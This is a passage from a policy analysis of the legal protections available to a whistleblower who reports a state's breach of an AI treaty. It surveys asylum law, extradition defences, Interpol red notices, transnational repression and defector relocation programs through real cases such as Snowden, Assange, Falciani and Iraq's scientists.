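Local officials repeatedly extorted money from Yueqing Zhang, who ran an auto parts business in Tianjin, China. In January 1999 he wrote to the mayor about corruption in three agencies, in a letter that three other business owners also signed. Officials closed his business, and police later beat him, gave him electric shocks and detained him for 15 days. In the Second Circuit's *Zhang v. Gonzales* (2005), Judge Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the immigration judge that merely suffering extortion does not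 make someone a refugee. But opposition to endemic corruption can be political when it "transcends mere self-protection" and challenges the authority or legitimacy of the regime.

None of these decisions granted asylum. The American courts sent Grava's and Zhang's cases back for a decision on why officials had harmed them. Klinko's went back because the board had not considered whether Ukraine could protect him or whether he could live safely elsewhere in the country.

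The engineer's argument is stronger than theirs in one respect. They exposed officials who were enriching themselves, whereas a hidden training run that the government directed is state policy, so State A could hardly blame it on a few dishonest individuals.

### Reports that do not qualify

Reports about a private company are much weaker grounds for asylum. Otgonbayar Lkhagvasuren spoke out against his former employer, a private company in Mongolia, for selling unsafe alcohol. In *Lkhagvasuren v. Lynch* (2016), the judges rejected his claim because he had not linked the government to the company's conduct or to the harm he alleged. An engineer whose laboratory had hidden the run from State A could be denied asylum for the same reason.

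A private quarrel is not enough for asylum. The Ninth Circuit (2010) turned down a neighbourhood block captain who recovered stolen building materials and was then attacked by a neighbour. He had reported one corrupt individual to the police and had not tried to expose corruption in government.

American law became stricter in 2005, when Congress required asylum applicants to show that their political opinion, or another protected characteristic, was "one central reason" for the harm. In *Matter of N-M-* (2011), the Board of Immigration Appeals applied this standard to an employee of a Colombian state health agency who had resisted dubious contracts and received death threats. The board held that retaliation for opposing corruption does not by itself prove a political motive, because an official may simply want revenge or to protect a profitable scheme. It said judges should consider how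 the person expressed their opposition, any evidence of the persecutor's motives, and how far the corruption reaches into the government.

According to the board, a whistleblower who reports out of a grudge or fear of prosecution is not expressing a political opinion. They can still qualify for asylum if their persecutor believes they hold one.

A report about a single workplace can also be enough to support an asylum claim. Isaacson (2012), in *Opposition to Corruption as a Political Opinion Supporting a Grant of Asylum*, describes the case of Ruqiang Yu, a team leader at a state-run aircraft factory in Shanghai. Yu lost his job and went to jail after trying to help workers the factory had not paid. The Second Circuit sent his case back because Yu had no financial motive, had acted for many others against a state institution, and had suffered retaliation from the police. An engineer at a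 government-backed laboratory could make much the same argument. Isaacson still advises applicants to submit evidence of wider corruption if they can get it.

### Prosecution and persecution

State A will probably reply that it wants to try the engineer for a crime. UNHCR describes a refugee as a victim of injustice, "not a fugitive from justice". Fear of the ordinary punishment under a general law does not make someone a refugee, even if they broke that law for political reasons, so a trial under a secrecy statute is not persecution in itself. The engineer would have to show that the penalty was disproportionate, that the trial would be unfair, or that the charge was a pretext for punishing an opinion.

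State A can argue that the prosecution is not a pretext because it would also prosecute someone who sold the same logs for money and had no view on the treaty. The engineer's best answer is that governments rarely charge people with holding an opinion and, as UNHCR also observes, usually accuse them of crimes against the state instead. The engineer's case would be stronger with evidence that State A had denounced the engineer as a traitor or sought a heavier sentence than it does for ordinary leaks.

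UNHCR also notes that officials often have to judge a foreign law by comparing it with their own country's. This could hurt the engineer's claim, because the main American and British secrecy offences have no public interest defence, and an official in London might see nothing unusual in State A's charge. But if State B had promised in a treaty not to punish people who report to the inspection body, its officials would have good reason to regard State A's prosecution as illegitimate.

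If State A is a democracy, the engineer can hire a lawyer, appeal and speak to the press, and asylum authorities will generally presume that its courts are fair. Jeremy Hinzman, an American soldier who deserted to Canada to avoid serving in Iraq, lost his claim in 2007 partly because he had not used the legal protections available at home. The engineer would probably lose for a similar reason, unless the likely sentence was extreme or the trial would be secret.

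Whistleblowers' asylum claims occasionally make progress. In the case behind the Ninth Circuit's *Massetti v. Gonzales*, an immigration judge accepted that someone who had exposed widespread corruption in Italy's financial police had suffered political persecution, though this was only the first stage of the case. A protocol to the EU's founding treaties almost rules out asylum in one member state for citizens of another.

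If State A is China, the claim is much stronger. The engineer could face life in prison after a closed trial before judges who almost never acquit. Chinese authorities have also punished people for private contact with outsiders. Yun Jun Cao, a paediatrician, discovered in 1999 that staff at her hospital were killing newborns whose mothers lacked birth permits. The police arrested her after intercepting her letter to a Hong Kong reporter, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The engineer would still need to persuade the asylum authorities that they were not a spy, since every state prosecutes spies.

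### Serious crimes and the ban on return to torture

Article 1F of the Refugee Convention denies refugee status to people if there are serious reasons to believe that they committed certain grave acts, including war crimes or a serious non-political crime before they arrived. No conviction is necessary. Treason and espionage usually count as political offences, but theft usually does not, so State A might charge the engineer with stealing data. In *Lai v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (2005), a Federal Court of Appeal case, Canada's government used this article against a Chinese couple accused of smuggling. They were not whistleblowers, but the case shows how much a home state's allegations can matter.

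Non-refoulement is the ban on returning a person to a country where he or she faces persecution or torture. The Refugee Convention makes an exception for refugees who endanger the host country's security, but the Convention against Torture has none. Its Article 3 forbids return where there are substantial grounds for believing that the person would be in danger of torture, whatever the person did and whatever the torturer's reasons. A whistleblower could still rely on Article 3 if they could not prove that their persecution was politically motivated, or if Article 1F of the Refugee Convention excluded them from refugee status.

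Courthouse News' *Whistle-Blower Gets 2nd Chance at Asylum* describes a case involving this convention in which Isidro Perez-Ramirez, an analyst at a Mexican state agency, won another chance at protection. According to the article, he was tortured after exposing false payroll entries and expense claims. But the danger of torture is hard to prove, and a long prison sentence alone is not torture. The convention also does not require the host country to grant residence or admit the person's family.

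### Embassies and humanitarian visas

An engineer who cannot leave State A might enter State B's embassy. UNHCR explains that the building remains part of State A's territory, so an engineer inside it is not a refugee under the convention. State A's police may not enter without permission, but State A does not have to let the engineer travel to the airport. Latin American countries have a custom of granting asylum in embassies, but most other states do not recognize this custom.

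Two people who entered US diplomatic missions in China in 2012 met very different outcomes. In February, Wang Lijun, the police chief of Chongqing, entered the consulate in Chengdu and reportedly told diplomats that the wife of the city's party leader had murdered a British businessman. He left after about a day, and officials from Beijing took him into custody. A court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison for crimes that included defection. In April, the blind legal activist Chen Guangcheng took refuge in the embassy in Beijing. The two governments negotiated, and he flew to New York in May to study. Chen's case depended on diplomacy, and an engineer who had just exposed a treaty violation would need that help when relations between the governments were at their worst.

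A humanitarian visa would let the engineer travel legally and apply for asylum on arrival, but there is no general right to one. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law did not require Belgium to issue visas to a Syrian family who wanted to seek asylum there. Governments can still choose to issue such visas, and the inspection body could ask a government to do so.

### Snowden's search for asylum

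In Hong Kong in 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents about mass surveillance. American prosecutors charged him with theft of government property and two offences of disclosing secret information (IBTimes UK, *Edward Snowden*). On June 23 he flew to Moscow. The United States had cancelled his passport, and he spent more than five weeks in the airport's transit zone.

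By early July Snowden had asked 21 countries for asylum, according to WikiLeaks, which was helping him. Austria, Finland, Norway, Spain and others replied that applicants had to be on their soil. The refugee definition only requires a person to be outside their own country, but most national asylum systems have this additional rule. India, Italy and Poland refused outright. Relations with the United States probably mattered as well. On July 2 several European countries kept the Bolivian president's plane out of their airspace because of a false rumour that Snowden was on board.

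Venezuela, Nicaragua and Bolivia offered Snowden asylum, but he had no safe way to reach them. WhoWhatWhy incorrectly describes Russia as the only country that agreed to harbour him. The US attorney general tried to remove the grounds for asylum by promising Russia in writing that Snowden would not face torture or the death penalty. Russia still granted him temporary asylum for a year on August 1, 2013, and a week later President Barack Obama cancelled a summit with President Vladimir Putin. Russia later gave Snowden residence permits and, in 2022, citizenship.

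No Western authority decided whether Snowden met the refugee definition. Like other whistleblowers from democracies, he would have had to argue that prosecution in independent courts was persecution. His strongest arguments would have been the possible 30-year sentence on the original charges and the lack of a public interest defence. The refusals of his asylum requests also left him dependent on Russia, a rival of the United States, which gave critics a reason to question his loyalty.

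### Resolution 2060

In Resolution 2060, *Improving the protection of whistle-blowers* (2015), the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) called on governments to grant asylum, "as far as possible under national law", to whistleblowers threatened with retaliation at home, provided their disclosures met standards such as the Tshwane Principles. It also urged the United States to let Snowden return and raise a public interest defence. The vote was 88 to 7, with 10 abstentions, according to Agence Europe. Open Society Foundations' *Europeans Urge United States to Allow Edward Snowden a Public Interest Defense* describes the committee vote that March as the first call by an intergovernmental body for whistleblower asylum.

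The resolution was not binding, and members weakened it before adopting it. The draft said that whistleblowers should receive asylum in any member state. An amendment recorded by PACE added "in accordance with national legislation", which let governments keep the rules that had stopped Snowden from applying for asylum. Members voted 52 to 42 against another amendment, which would have asked the United States to let him "surrender to the US courts" instead of letting him return.

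Governments did little in response. The Committee of Ministers, which represents them, replied to a companion recommendation in *Improving the protection of whistle-blowers* (2016). It declined to prepare a convention on whistleblowers for the time being and did not mention asylum. PACE's *Improving the protection of whistle-blowers all over Europe* (2019) repeated the call and proposed letting whistleblowers apply from abroad in exceptional cases, which would have removed Snowden's main obstacle. The Committee of Ministers' reply, *Improving the protection of whistle-blowers all over Europe* (2020), again did not mention asylum. It also rejected a binding instrument, on the grounds that negotiations would be long and might fail. No member state appears to have created a special asylum route for whistleblowers.

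The parties to an AI treaty could agree that punishing someone for a good-faith report to the inspection body counts as persecution for political opinion. This would be narrower than the general right the assembly wanted or the asylum promise in the draft AI treaty. Asylum authorities would still check the whistleblower's story and apply the exclusion rules, but the whistleblower would no longer have to prove the hardest part of the refugee definition.

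### Newer limits on asylum

The United States normally requires people to apply for asylum within a year of arrival. An engineer who had worked in California for three years before reporting State A would need the exception for changed circumstances. The applicant in *Matter of N-M-* applied late but qualified for a related exception, for extraordinary circumstances.

A January 2025 proclamation barred asylum for people who cross the southern border without permission. That July, a federal judge ruled that the president lacked this power, and the government appealed. An engineer who flies in on a valid visa would avoid that restriction, but not a general freeze on asylum decisions. In late November 2025, after an Afghan man was accused of shooting two National Guard members in Washington, the agency that handles most applications from people already in the country paused all its asylum decisions.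 Applicants can usually stay while they wait, but they cannot bring over a spouse and children until they are granted asylum, so a delay gives State A more time to pressure the family.

The EU's new asylum rules, which took effect in June 2026, put applicants into an accelerated procedure of about three months if 20% or fewer of the applicants from their country receive protection. That could harm a whistleblower from a country that persecutes few other people, because inspectors might still be checking the whistleblower's evidence when the decision is due. The rules make an exception for groups whose need for protection is not reflected in the national rate, and the whistleblower should invoke it immediately.

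The EU has also made it easier for member states to reject a claim without examining it if the applicant passed through a country they consider safe, even if the person has no other ties there. An engineer who plans to seek asylum in the EU should therefore take a direct flight if possible.

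## Extradition, Interpol notices and pursuit in exile

Asylum protects the engineer only in the country that grants it, and State A can ask any other country to arrest the engineer. Extradition is the formal handover of a person from one state to another for trial or punishment. Several whistleblowers have defeated extradition requests, but one first spent almost a year unable to leave the country where police had arrested him.

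### How a request proceeds

Suppose the engineer has asylum in State B and takes a holiday in State C. State A sends State C an arrest warrant and a request that describes the alleged offence, the law it allegedly broke and the possible penalty. In urgent cases, State A can ask for an arrest first and send these papers later. The European Convention on Extradition of 1957 allows at most 40 days in custody while State C waits for the papers.

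A judge in State C then decides whether the request meets the legal conditions, but normally not whether the engineer is guilty. If the courts allow the extradition, a minister usually makes the final decision and may still refuse.

EU countries use a faster procedure among themselves, the European arrest warrant, in which judges decide whether to hand a person over. It has no exception for political offences, and for 32 categories of serious crime, including fraud and computer crime, judges don't check whether the conduct is a crime in their own country. An engineer wanted by one EU government for copying data could therefore lose two of the main defences against extradition in every other EU country.

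### Four defences

Double criminality is the rule that a person can be extradited only for conduct that is a crime in both countries. It may help an engineer accused of disclosing state secrets, because the secrecy law of the country asked to extradite usually protects only that country's own secrets. Some judges would refuse the request for that reason, while others would ask whether the act would be a crime if the secrets were their own country's.

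Judges apply the rule to each charge separately. In a 2025 case described by the law firm Willkie (2025), Spain's National Court allowed extradition to the United States on only two of five charges, largely because the facts did not amount to conspiracy under Spanish law. A related rule, specialty, lets the requesting state try the person only for offences the extraditing state approved. State A could not have the engineer extradited for data theft and then add a treason charge without State C's consent.

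The political offence exception bars extradition for crimes against the state as such. INTERPOL's *Repository of Practice* (2024), a guide to how the international police organization applies its own rules, borrows extradition law's distinction between pure and relative political offences. A pure political offence, such as treason or espionage, harms only the public interest. A relative offence also harms private interests, so officials have to decide whether its political or its ordinary side predominates. Theft of trade secrets usually counts as an ordinary crime because it has a private victim. A state pursuing a whistleblower accused of taking a laboratory's secrets therefore has a good reason to leave the word "espionage" out of its request.

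| Charge against the engineer | A crime in State C too? | Political offence? | Help from Interpol? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing state secrets | Disputed | Usually | Normally refused |
| Theft of trade secrets | Usually | Usually not | Possible |
| Unauthorized copying of data | Usually | Usually not | Possible |
| Exporting controlled technology without a licence | Often | Doubtful | Possible |

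The 1957 convention also forbids extradition for an ordinary offence if there are substantial grounds for believing that the charge is a means of punishing someone's political opinions. The engineer's lawyer would point out that State A directed the laboratory and that the copied logs show a treaty violation.

An export charge could be the hardest to answer. According to the *Repository of Practice*, Interpol will usually help pursue people who export goods with nuclear uses without a licence, because international rules require states to control such trade. If the AI treaty required its parties to control exports of models or chips, State A could cite the treaty to justify pursuing the person who reported the treaty violation.

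Whatever the charge, a person can also resist extradition on the ground that they risk ill-treatment or an unfair trial. In *Liu v. Poland* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights held that Poland could not extradite a Taiwanese fraud suspect to China, because torture and other ill-treatment in Chinese detention were so widespread that he did not have to show a particular risk to himself. An engineer from a Chinese laboratory would therefore have a strong defence in any country bound by that court, but one from a democracy would have to show that the trial would be flagrantly unfair, which is much harder.

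Refugee status generally prevents extradition to the country the refugee fled. But State C does not always have to accept State B's decision, and may examine the claim again while the engineer waits in custody.

### Falciani, Efimova and Assange

Hervé Falciani, a computer specialist at HSBC's private bank in Geneva, took data on about 24,000 customers, which several governments used to pursue tax evaders. Switzerland asked Spain to extradite him, but Spain's National Court refused in May 2013 because the alleged acts were not crimes under Spanish law. The court added that charges of revealing secrets could not be used to protect suspected illegal activity, according to Fox News' *Spain refuses to hand over to Switzerland ex-HSBC worker* (2015). An engineer facing extradition for breaking a secrecy law to expose a treaty violation could make the same argument.

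In 2015 a Swiss court convicted Falciani in his absence of aggravated economic espionage, under the same article used to convict Stanley Adams, and sentenced him to five years. Spain had already refused to extradite him, but Spanish police arrested him again in April 2018 while he was on his way to a conference about protecting whistleblowers. Swissinfo's *Spain denies Swiss extradition request for HSBC whistleblower* reports that the National Court refused extradition a second time that September, again because the Swiss offence had no Spanish equivalent. The Spanish refusals did not bind any other country.

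Maria Efimova, a Russian former employee of Pilatus Bank in Malta, had helped the journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia, who died in a car bombing in October 2017. Malta wanted Efimova on ordinary charges of defrauding the bank of about €2,000 and making false accusations against police officers. She surrendered in Athens in March 2018. A Greek court refused to hand her over in April, and Greece's Supreme Court upheld the refusal on June 14.

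The reasons for Greece's refusal to extradite Maria Efimova to Malta are disputed. The Shift's *Maria Efimova wins case, no extradition to Malta* (2018) says that the courts doubted she would be safe and get a fair trial. According to MaltaToday's *Maria Efimova's release by Greek court was not based on concerns*, an official translation of the April ruling instead says that Malta had not first issued a national arrest warrant and that the charges were too minor. Efimova called the translation doctored, noting that it had 21 pages and the Greek original 134. The case is therefore weak evidence that European judges will protect a whistleblower from another EU country's courts, but it shows that a badly prepared request can fail.

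Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, was a publisher and not an insider. British police arrested him in April 2019. He faced 18 US charges over Chelsea Manning's leaks, 17 under the Espionage Act and one of conspiring to break into a computer. The UK-US extradition treaty forbids extradition for political offences, but a British judge held in January 2021 that Assange could not rely on that clause because Parliament had left it out of the Extradition Act 2003.

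In January 2021 a British judge refused to extradite Julian Assange to the United States because of the risk that he would kill himself in an American prison. The High Court reversed her decision that December after the United States gave assurances about his treatment. In May 2024 it let him appeal on whether he, as a foreigner, could rely on the American right to free speech. He ended the case the next month by pleading guilty to one count of conspiracy, and was sentenced to the five years he had already spent in a British prison.

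### What a red notice is

A red notice is a request to police worldwide to locate and arrest someone pending extradition or similar legal action. Interpol's secretariat issues it when a member country asks. It is not an arrest warrant, and each country decides what effect to give it. The United States does not arrest people on a red notice alone. The United Arab Emirates needed one before it could arrest an Irish crime suspect in October 2024, and its police detained him within an hour of publication, according to Interpol. A country can also send a similar request, called a "diffusion", directly to the countries it chooses.

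Article 3 of Interpol's constitution forbids any activity of a "political, military, religious or racial character". Under this rule, Interpol refused to record a request for a counterespionage official suspected of disclosing state secrets. It also refused to record one for a member of a military unit who had tried to sell encryption keys, because people often commit treason and espionage for money. An engineer who had accepted payment could therefore still benefit from Article 3. Interpol also refuses requests from a refugee's country of origin if the refugee has protection against that country.

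An Interpol task force checks red notice requests before publication. It looks at the facts as well as the name of the charge, but it doesn't weigh evidence. If State A described the engineer as a thief who copied company files for profit, the task force might have no reason to suspect otherwise.

After publication, the engineer can complain to the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files. The commission has four months to tell people whether Interpol holds data on them and nine months to decide whether to delete the data, though it can extend both periods. McHenry and Kamara (2025), in *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara*, acknowledged a large backlog and significant delays. The commission can decide only whether the data comply with Interpol's rules, not whether a person is guilty or whether either side's facts are true. It hears no testimony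 and its decisions cannot be appealed, according to the International Bar Association's *2024 INTERPOL Repository of Practice*.

### Jonathan Taylor in Croatia

Jonathan Taylor, a British lawyer, worked in Monaco for the Dutch oil services company SBM Offshore. In 2012 he provided evidence that the company had paid bribes for contracts, and it later settled with the Dutch authorities for $240 million, according to BBC's *Jonathan Taylor*. Croatian police arrested him on a red notice in July 2020, when he landed in Dubrovnik for a family holiday. Monaco wanted to question him about a claim that he had demanded money to keep quiet. Taylor denied the claim, and SBM said it had not influenced the extradition request.

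Monaco withdrew its arrest warrant for Jonathan Taylor that December, and the red notice was gone by March 2021, according to his supporters' *Urgent letter to Croatian Minister of Justice* (Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe). But the extradition request was separate, and the Croatian courts continued to consider it. In May, the Supreme Court recognized Taylor as a whistleblower but still upheld his extradition, although Monaco had never charged him with an offence. The justice minister finally refused the request on July 7, 2021, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *UK whistleblower Jonathan Taylor finally freed from extradition torment* (2021). Taylor's release depended on the minister's discretion because every court had ruled against him.

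### How often states misuse notices

Interpol issued a record 15,548 red notices in 2024. Its task force refused or cancelled 2,462 notices and diffusions that year, 54% more than in 2023, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Increasing number of INTERPOL Red Notices issued*. Only 194 of these decisions cited Article 3 and 111 cited human rights, according to Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Deleted or cancelled Interpol notices and diffusions in 2024*. Most were based on other grounds, such as missing information.

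Interpol says about 5% of red notice requests break its rules, but this counts only the violations its staff detected. A political case disguised as fraud may pass, and the record of the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files (CCF) suggests that some do. New complaints and requests for access rose from 975 in 2017 to 2,586 in 2024, according to Red Notice Law Journal's *INTERPOL's CCF annual activity report for 2024* (2026). The commission found that the data broke the rules in about 60% of the deletion cases it decided in 2024. In the harder cases, which its members discussed in session, complainants lost 65% of the time. Complainants are not a random sample, so neither percentage can be applied to all notices.

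In January 2026 the BBC and the French investigative outlet Disclose published findings from thousands of files leaked by an Interpol whistleblower. JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026) reports that Russia had the most active red notices in September 2024 (4,817), followed by Peru (4,457) and Tajikistan (3,493). Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes* reports that close to half of the Russian files reviewed by Interpol's oversight commission in 2024 broke Interpol's rules. Interpol tightened its checks on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but Disclose reports that it has since relaxed them. Fewer than 10% of the roughly 86,000 active red notices are public, so a whistleblower might learn of one only at a border.

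Cancelling a notice doesn't always free the person. Moroccan police arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur activist, at Casablanca airport in July 2021 on a Chinese red notice. Interpol cancelled it within weeks, but China had formally requested his extradition, and he spent 43 months in jail (Tatlow, 2026, *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'*). Tatlow also reports that Interpol's members have formally adopted a "silver notice" for tracing assets. Ben Keith, a lawyer who handles Interpol cases, warns that it is easier to get than a red notice and harder to remove, and that banks may respond by freezing accounts. If they did, State A could cut off an exiled engineer's savings without having anyone arrested.

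### Threats, spyware and attacks

A state or company can also pursue a whistleblower without asking another country for help. Gradi Koko Lobanga and Navy Malela worked in the audit department of Afriland First Bank's subsidiary in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They reported suspected money laundering internally, then leaked documents to campaign groups and the media. Both went into exile in Europe. The bank accused them of theft, forgery and breaking bank secrecy, according to Africanews (2021).

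In February 2021 the bank's lawyers announced that a Kinshasa court had sentenced both men to death in their absence the previous September, according to *Gradi Koko & Navy Malela* by PPLAAF, a group that supports African whistleblowers. OCCRP's *Whistleblowers report death threats over DRC bank fraud revelation* notes that neither PPLAAF nor journalists could find the judgment at the time. European countries do not extradite people who face execution, but a conviction like this can make travel elsewhere dangerous. Announcing it was also a threat, whether or not the judgment was genuine.

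Some states kill whistleblowers abroad. Alexander Litvinenko, an officer in Russia's security service, said publicly in 1998 that his superiors had ordered him to murder a businessman. He fled to Britain and died in London in 2006 after two men poisoned him with radioactive polonium. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the killing, but Russia has never handed over the suspects.

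Spyware is cheaper and harder to trace. In 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found signs of Pegasus on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada. Pegasus is a commercial program that can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. Such a program on the engineer's phone could reveal the inspectors' questions and the names of colleagues still in State A.

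Freedom House, an American research organization, counted 1,219 physical incidents of cross-border repression between 2014 and 2024, committed by 48 governments in 103 countries. China was responsible for more than a fifth. The count includes detentions, unlawful deportations, assaults and killings, but not spyware, threats or pressure on relatives at home.

Host countries have begun to treat transnational repression as a separate crime. Canada passed a law in 2024 against intimidating people on behalf of a foreign state, and Britain's National Security Act 2023 covers similar conduct. In 2023 an American jury convicted three men, including a retired New York police sergeant, over a campaign to force a former Chinese official living in New Jersey to return to China. The G7 countries condemned transnational repression in a joint statement in June 2025. These measures work best against helpers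 who live in the host country, and do little against someone who sends spyware from abroad or leaves before the police arrive.

### A bar on extradition and a warning to Interpol

An AI treaty could provide that a protected report is never an extraditable offence. The rule should bar parties from extraditing a person for making the report or obtaining the evidence in it, whatever offence the request names. Otherwise State A could avoid the rule by charging the engineer with theft. States have already used treaties to change extradition law, though to make extradition easier. The 1997 convention on terrorist bombings, for example, stops its parties from refusing extradition on the ground that a bombing was a political offence.

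Each party would have to write the rule into its extradition law, or a judge might not apply it, as the British judge did not apply the treaty clause in Assange's case. The rule would not bind countries outside the treaty, so the engineer could still be arrested when travelling to one of them.

Governments would object that a spy could steal thousands of files, report one of them and become immune. The rule could prevent this by covering only the evidence in the report. A judge could then refuse extradition over the logs and consider any other files separately. If the person were extradited over those other files, the principle of specialty would stop State A from also prosecuting them over the logs. The inspection body could help by certifying what it received and when.

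The inspection body could also warn Interpol before State A asks for a notice. When Interpol applies Article 3, it considers, among other factors, the position of "another international entity". The inspection body would probably need a cooperation agreement with Interpol to count as one. Interpol was still inviting proposals on the files commission's rules in July 2026, according to INTERPOL's *Call for contributions from Civil Society* (2026), so reformers could ask for a fast procedure for such warnings. The task force would learn from a warning that the alleged thief had reported a treaty violation, which State A's request left out.

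An early warning is risky because State A's police also belong to Interpol, and a leak would identify the engineer if they are still anonymous. The inspection body should therefore wait until State A knows who made the report or the engineer has reached safety, and should get the engineer's consent before sending the warning.

A warning to Interpol alone would not have freed Taylor or Hasan, because in both cases the extradition request remained after the notice ended. The inspection body should send the same warning to the justice ministries of all other treaty parties, and the treaty should require those ministries to consider it before they detain anyone.

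## Relocation programs for defectors and witnesses

Protection from extradition is of little use to an engineer who cannot get out of State A or earn a living abroad. Relocation programs solve both problems for a few people. A government or court chooses someone for the value of their information and arranges their entry, housing, income and security, sometimes with a new identity. The host can accept people who are still inside State A or who don't meet the refugee definition. But nobody has a right to relocation, and the host may lose interest once it has the information.

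When Congress was considering a power to bring useful foreigners into the United States, the CIA (1949) told a House committee's staff that the measure served "the national intelligence mission" and was unrelated to humanitarian immigration bills.

### The American programs

Under section 3508 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the CIA's director, the attorney general and the head of the immigration service can jointly admit a foreigner for permanent residence if they decide that this serves national security or is essential to the intelligence mission. The usual grounds for refusing entry do not apply. According to FindLaw's *50 U.S.C. § 3508*, the limit is 100 people a year, including immediate family. If every defector brought a spouse and two children, the CIA could take only 25 a year.

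Congress created the S visa in 1994, after the first bombing of the World Trade Center, for informants in criminal and terrorism cases. The U.S. Department of Justice's *S Visa Program* gives the yearly limits as 200 people with information about criminal organizations and 50 with information about terrorist ones, not counting spouses, parents and children. A law enforcement agency must apply for the visa and take responsibility for the informant. According to *Immigration* (Ester, 2007), a report by Congress's research service, informants can stay for three years and must report to the government every quarter. They may contest deportation only by arguing that it would put them in danger. Those whose information contributes substantially to a successful case can become permanent residents.

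The United States admitted 511 informants on S visas between fiscal 1995 and 2004, about a fifth of the number the law permitted. The engineer would probably not qualify, because a foreign government's breach of a treaty is not usually an American crime. Someone who reported the smuggling of American chips to State A would have a better chance. In 2006 the Senate passed a bill to extend S visas to people with critical knowledge of weapons of mass destruction, but it never became law. A much older provision, in OpenJurist's *50 USC 47c*, allows foreigners to become residents if they earn a reward for information about illegal nuclear weapons or material, so a visa for people who report AI treaty violations would have a precedent.

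The federal witness program offers the most help after arrival. The US Marshals Service relocates witnesses in serious criminal cases, along with their families, gives them new names, and pays their living costs until they can support themselves. The statute sets no quota. Witnesses must agree to testify, obey the law and keep their old identity secret. The Marshals have protected more than 19,000 people since 1971 and say that no one who followed the rules has been killed. A new name would be a serious drawback for an AI researcher, who could no longer show employers their publications.

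In the *Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992*, the U.S. Congress offered permanent residence to scientists and engineers with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced fields. Applicants did not have to provide information or have a job offer. American officials feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills to hostile states. The original limit was 750 people, excluding spouses and children, according to Justia (2005). The program lapsed in 1996, and in 2002 Congress revived it for four years with a limit of 950.

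### A court without territory

The International Criminal Court has no territory where it can resettle witnesses, so it signs relocation agreements with states, which still decide case by case whether to accept someone. Only a minority of its members have signed one. The court treats relocation as a last resort because it uproots whole families, often for good. A special fund, which depends on voluntary contributions, helps pay for hosting witnesses in countries that are willing to take them but cannot afford to.

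| Program | Limit | Main condition | Would it take the engineer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA power | 100 people a year, family included | Value to national security or intelligence | Yes, if the CIA wants the information |
| S visa | 250 informants a year, plus family | Help with a criminal or terrorism case | Unlikely, unless State A's conduct is also an American crime |
| US witness program | None in the statute | Testimony in a serious case | Only if there is an American prosecution |
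| International Criminal Court | Host states decide | Danger that lesser measures cannot prevent | No, because the court does not try breaches of an AI treaty |
| Soviet Scientists Act (expired) | 950 scientists, plus family | Expertise | A version for AI could, with or without a report |

### Resolution 1441 and Iraq's scientists

In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave inspectors something close to a relocation power. They could interview Iraqis abroad, without Iraqi observers, and help them and their families travel, but no Iraqis went. *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (United Nations, 2002) includes the full text of the resolution.

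The resolution did not say where these people would live afterwards. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, worried about taking Iraqis and their large families out of the country and then holding them "perhaps indefinitely", according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war. American officials admitted they had not thought this through. The United States promised permanent resettlement only in January 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Vows to Give Asylum to Key Iraqis*, and wanted about two dozen scientists to go to Cyprus for interviews. Blix insisted that the scientists had to consent. In Time's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad*, he said the inspectors would not abduct anybody or serve as "a defection agency".

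Most scientists would not even talk privately inside Iraq. Blix's inspectors requested 54 private interviews and held 14, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. *UN team 'acted like Mafia', says Iraqi scientist* (Hendawi, 2003) reports that the physicist Faleh Hassan said an inspector had offered to get him out of Iraq as an escort for his sick wife, who would be treated abroad. He refused and called the offer "Mafia-like behaviour". It is hard to know whether Hassan meant it, since accepting could have been fatal. A senior American official said that Saddam Hussein had ordered the killing of scientists who cooperated, and of their families, according to Al Bawaba's *Iraqi scientists refuse private interviews with U.N. inspectors* (2003).

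According to the Iraq Inquiry, on March 7, 2003, Blix was still only planning to request interviews abroad. The inspectors left on March 18. Two days later, with the war under way, the US Senate passed the *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003*. The bill, which never became law, would have admitted up to 500 weapons scientists and their relatives. It mentioned information given to UN inspectors, but also required applicants to inform the US government.

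Fear was probably not the only reason so few people talked. Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons left, so many scientists who said they had nothing to reveal may have been telling the truth. But John Scarlett, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, listed Iraq's failure to volunteer scientists for interviews abroad among the signs of deceit, according to the Iraq Inquiry. Inspectors of AI laboratories should not infer deceit when staff decline to go abroad.

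### Defectors who stayed and defectors who returned

Relocating defectors can help expose treaty violations. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet laboratory director, defected to Britain in 1989. His account led Britain and the United States to confront Moscow, and their experts visited suspected biological weapons sites in 1991. Ken Alibek, a more senior official in the same program, moved to the United States in 1992 and described its full scale. Accounts from two insiders at different levels were much harder to dismiss than one. Some of Alibek's later claims remain disputed, including that Russia had combined smallpox with other viruses, and he was earning his living in American biodefence by the time he made them.

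Vitaly Stepanov worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, and his wife Yuliya, a runner, secretly recorded athletes and coaches. They left Russia around the time German television broadcast their evidence in December 2014, and later settled in the United States. An international investigation confirmed systematic doping, and the sport's world governing body suspended Russia in 2015. Grigory Rodchenkov, who ran Moscow's drug-testing laboratory, fled to Los Angeles that November and described how he had helped swap urine samples at the 2014 Winter Olympics. He now lives in hiding under American protection. All three acted years before the anti-doping code banned retaliation.

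In 2016 hackers broke into Yuliya Stepanova's account in the World Anti-Doping Agency's database, where athletes record their whereabouts, and she and her family moved again. A treaty body that relocates people should keep their addresses out of its ordinary systems.

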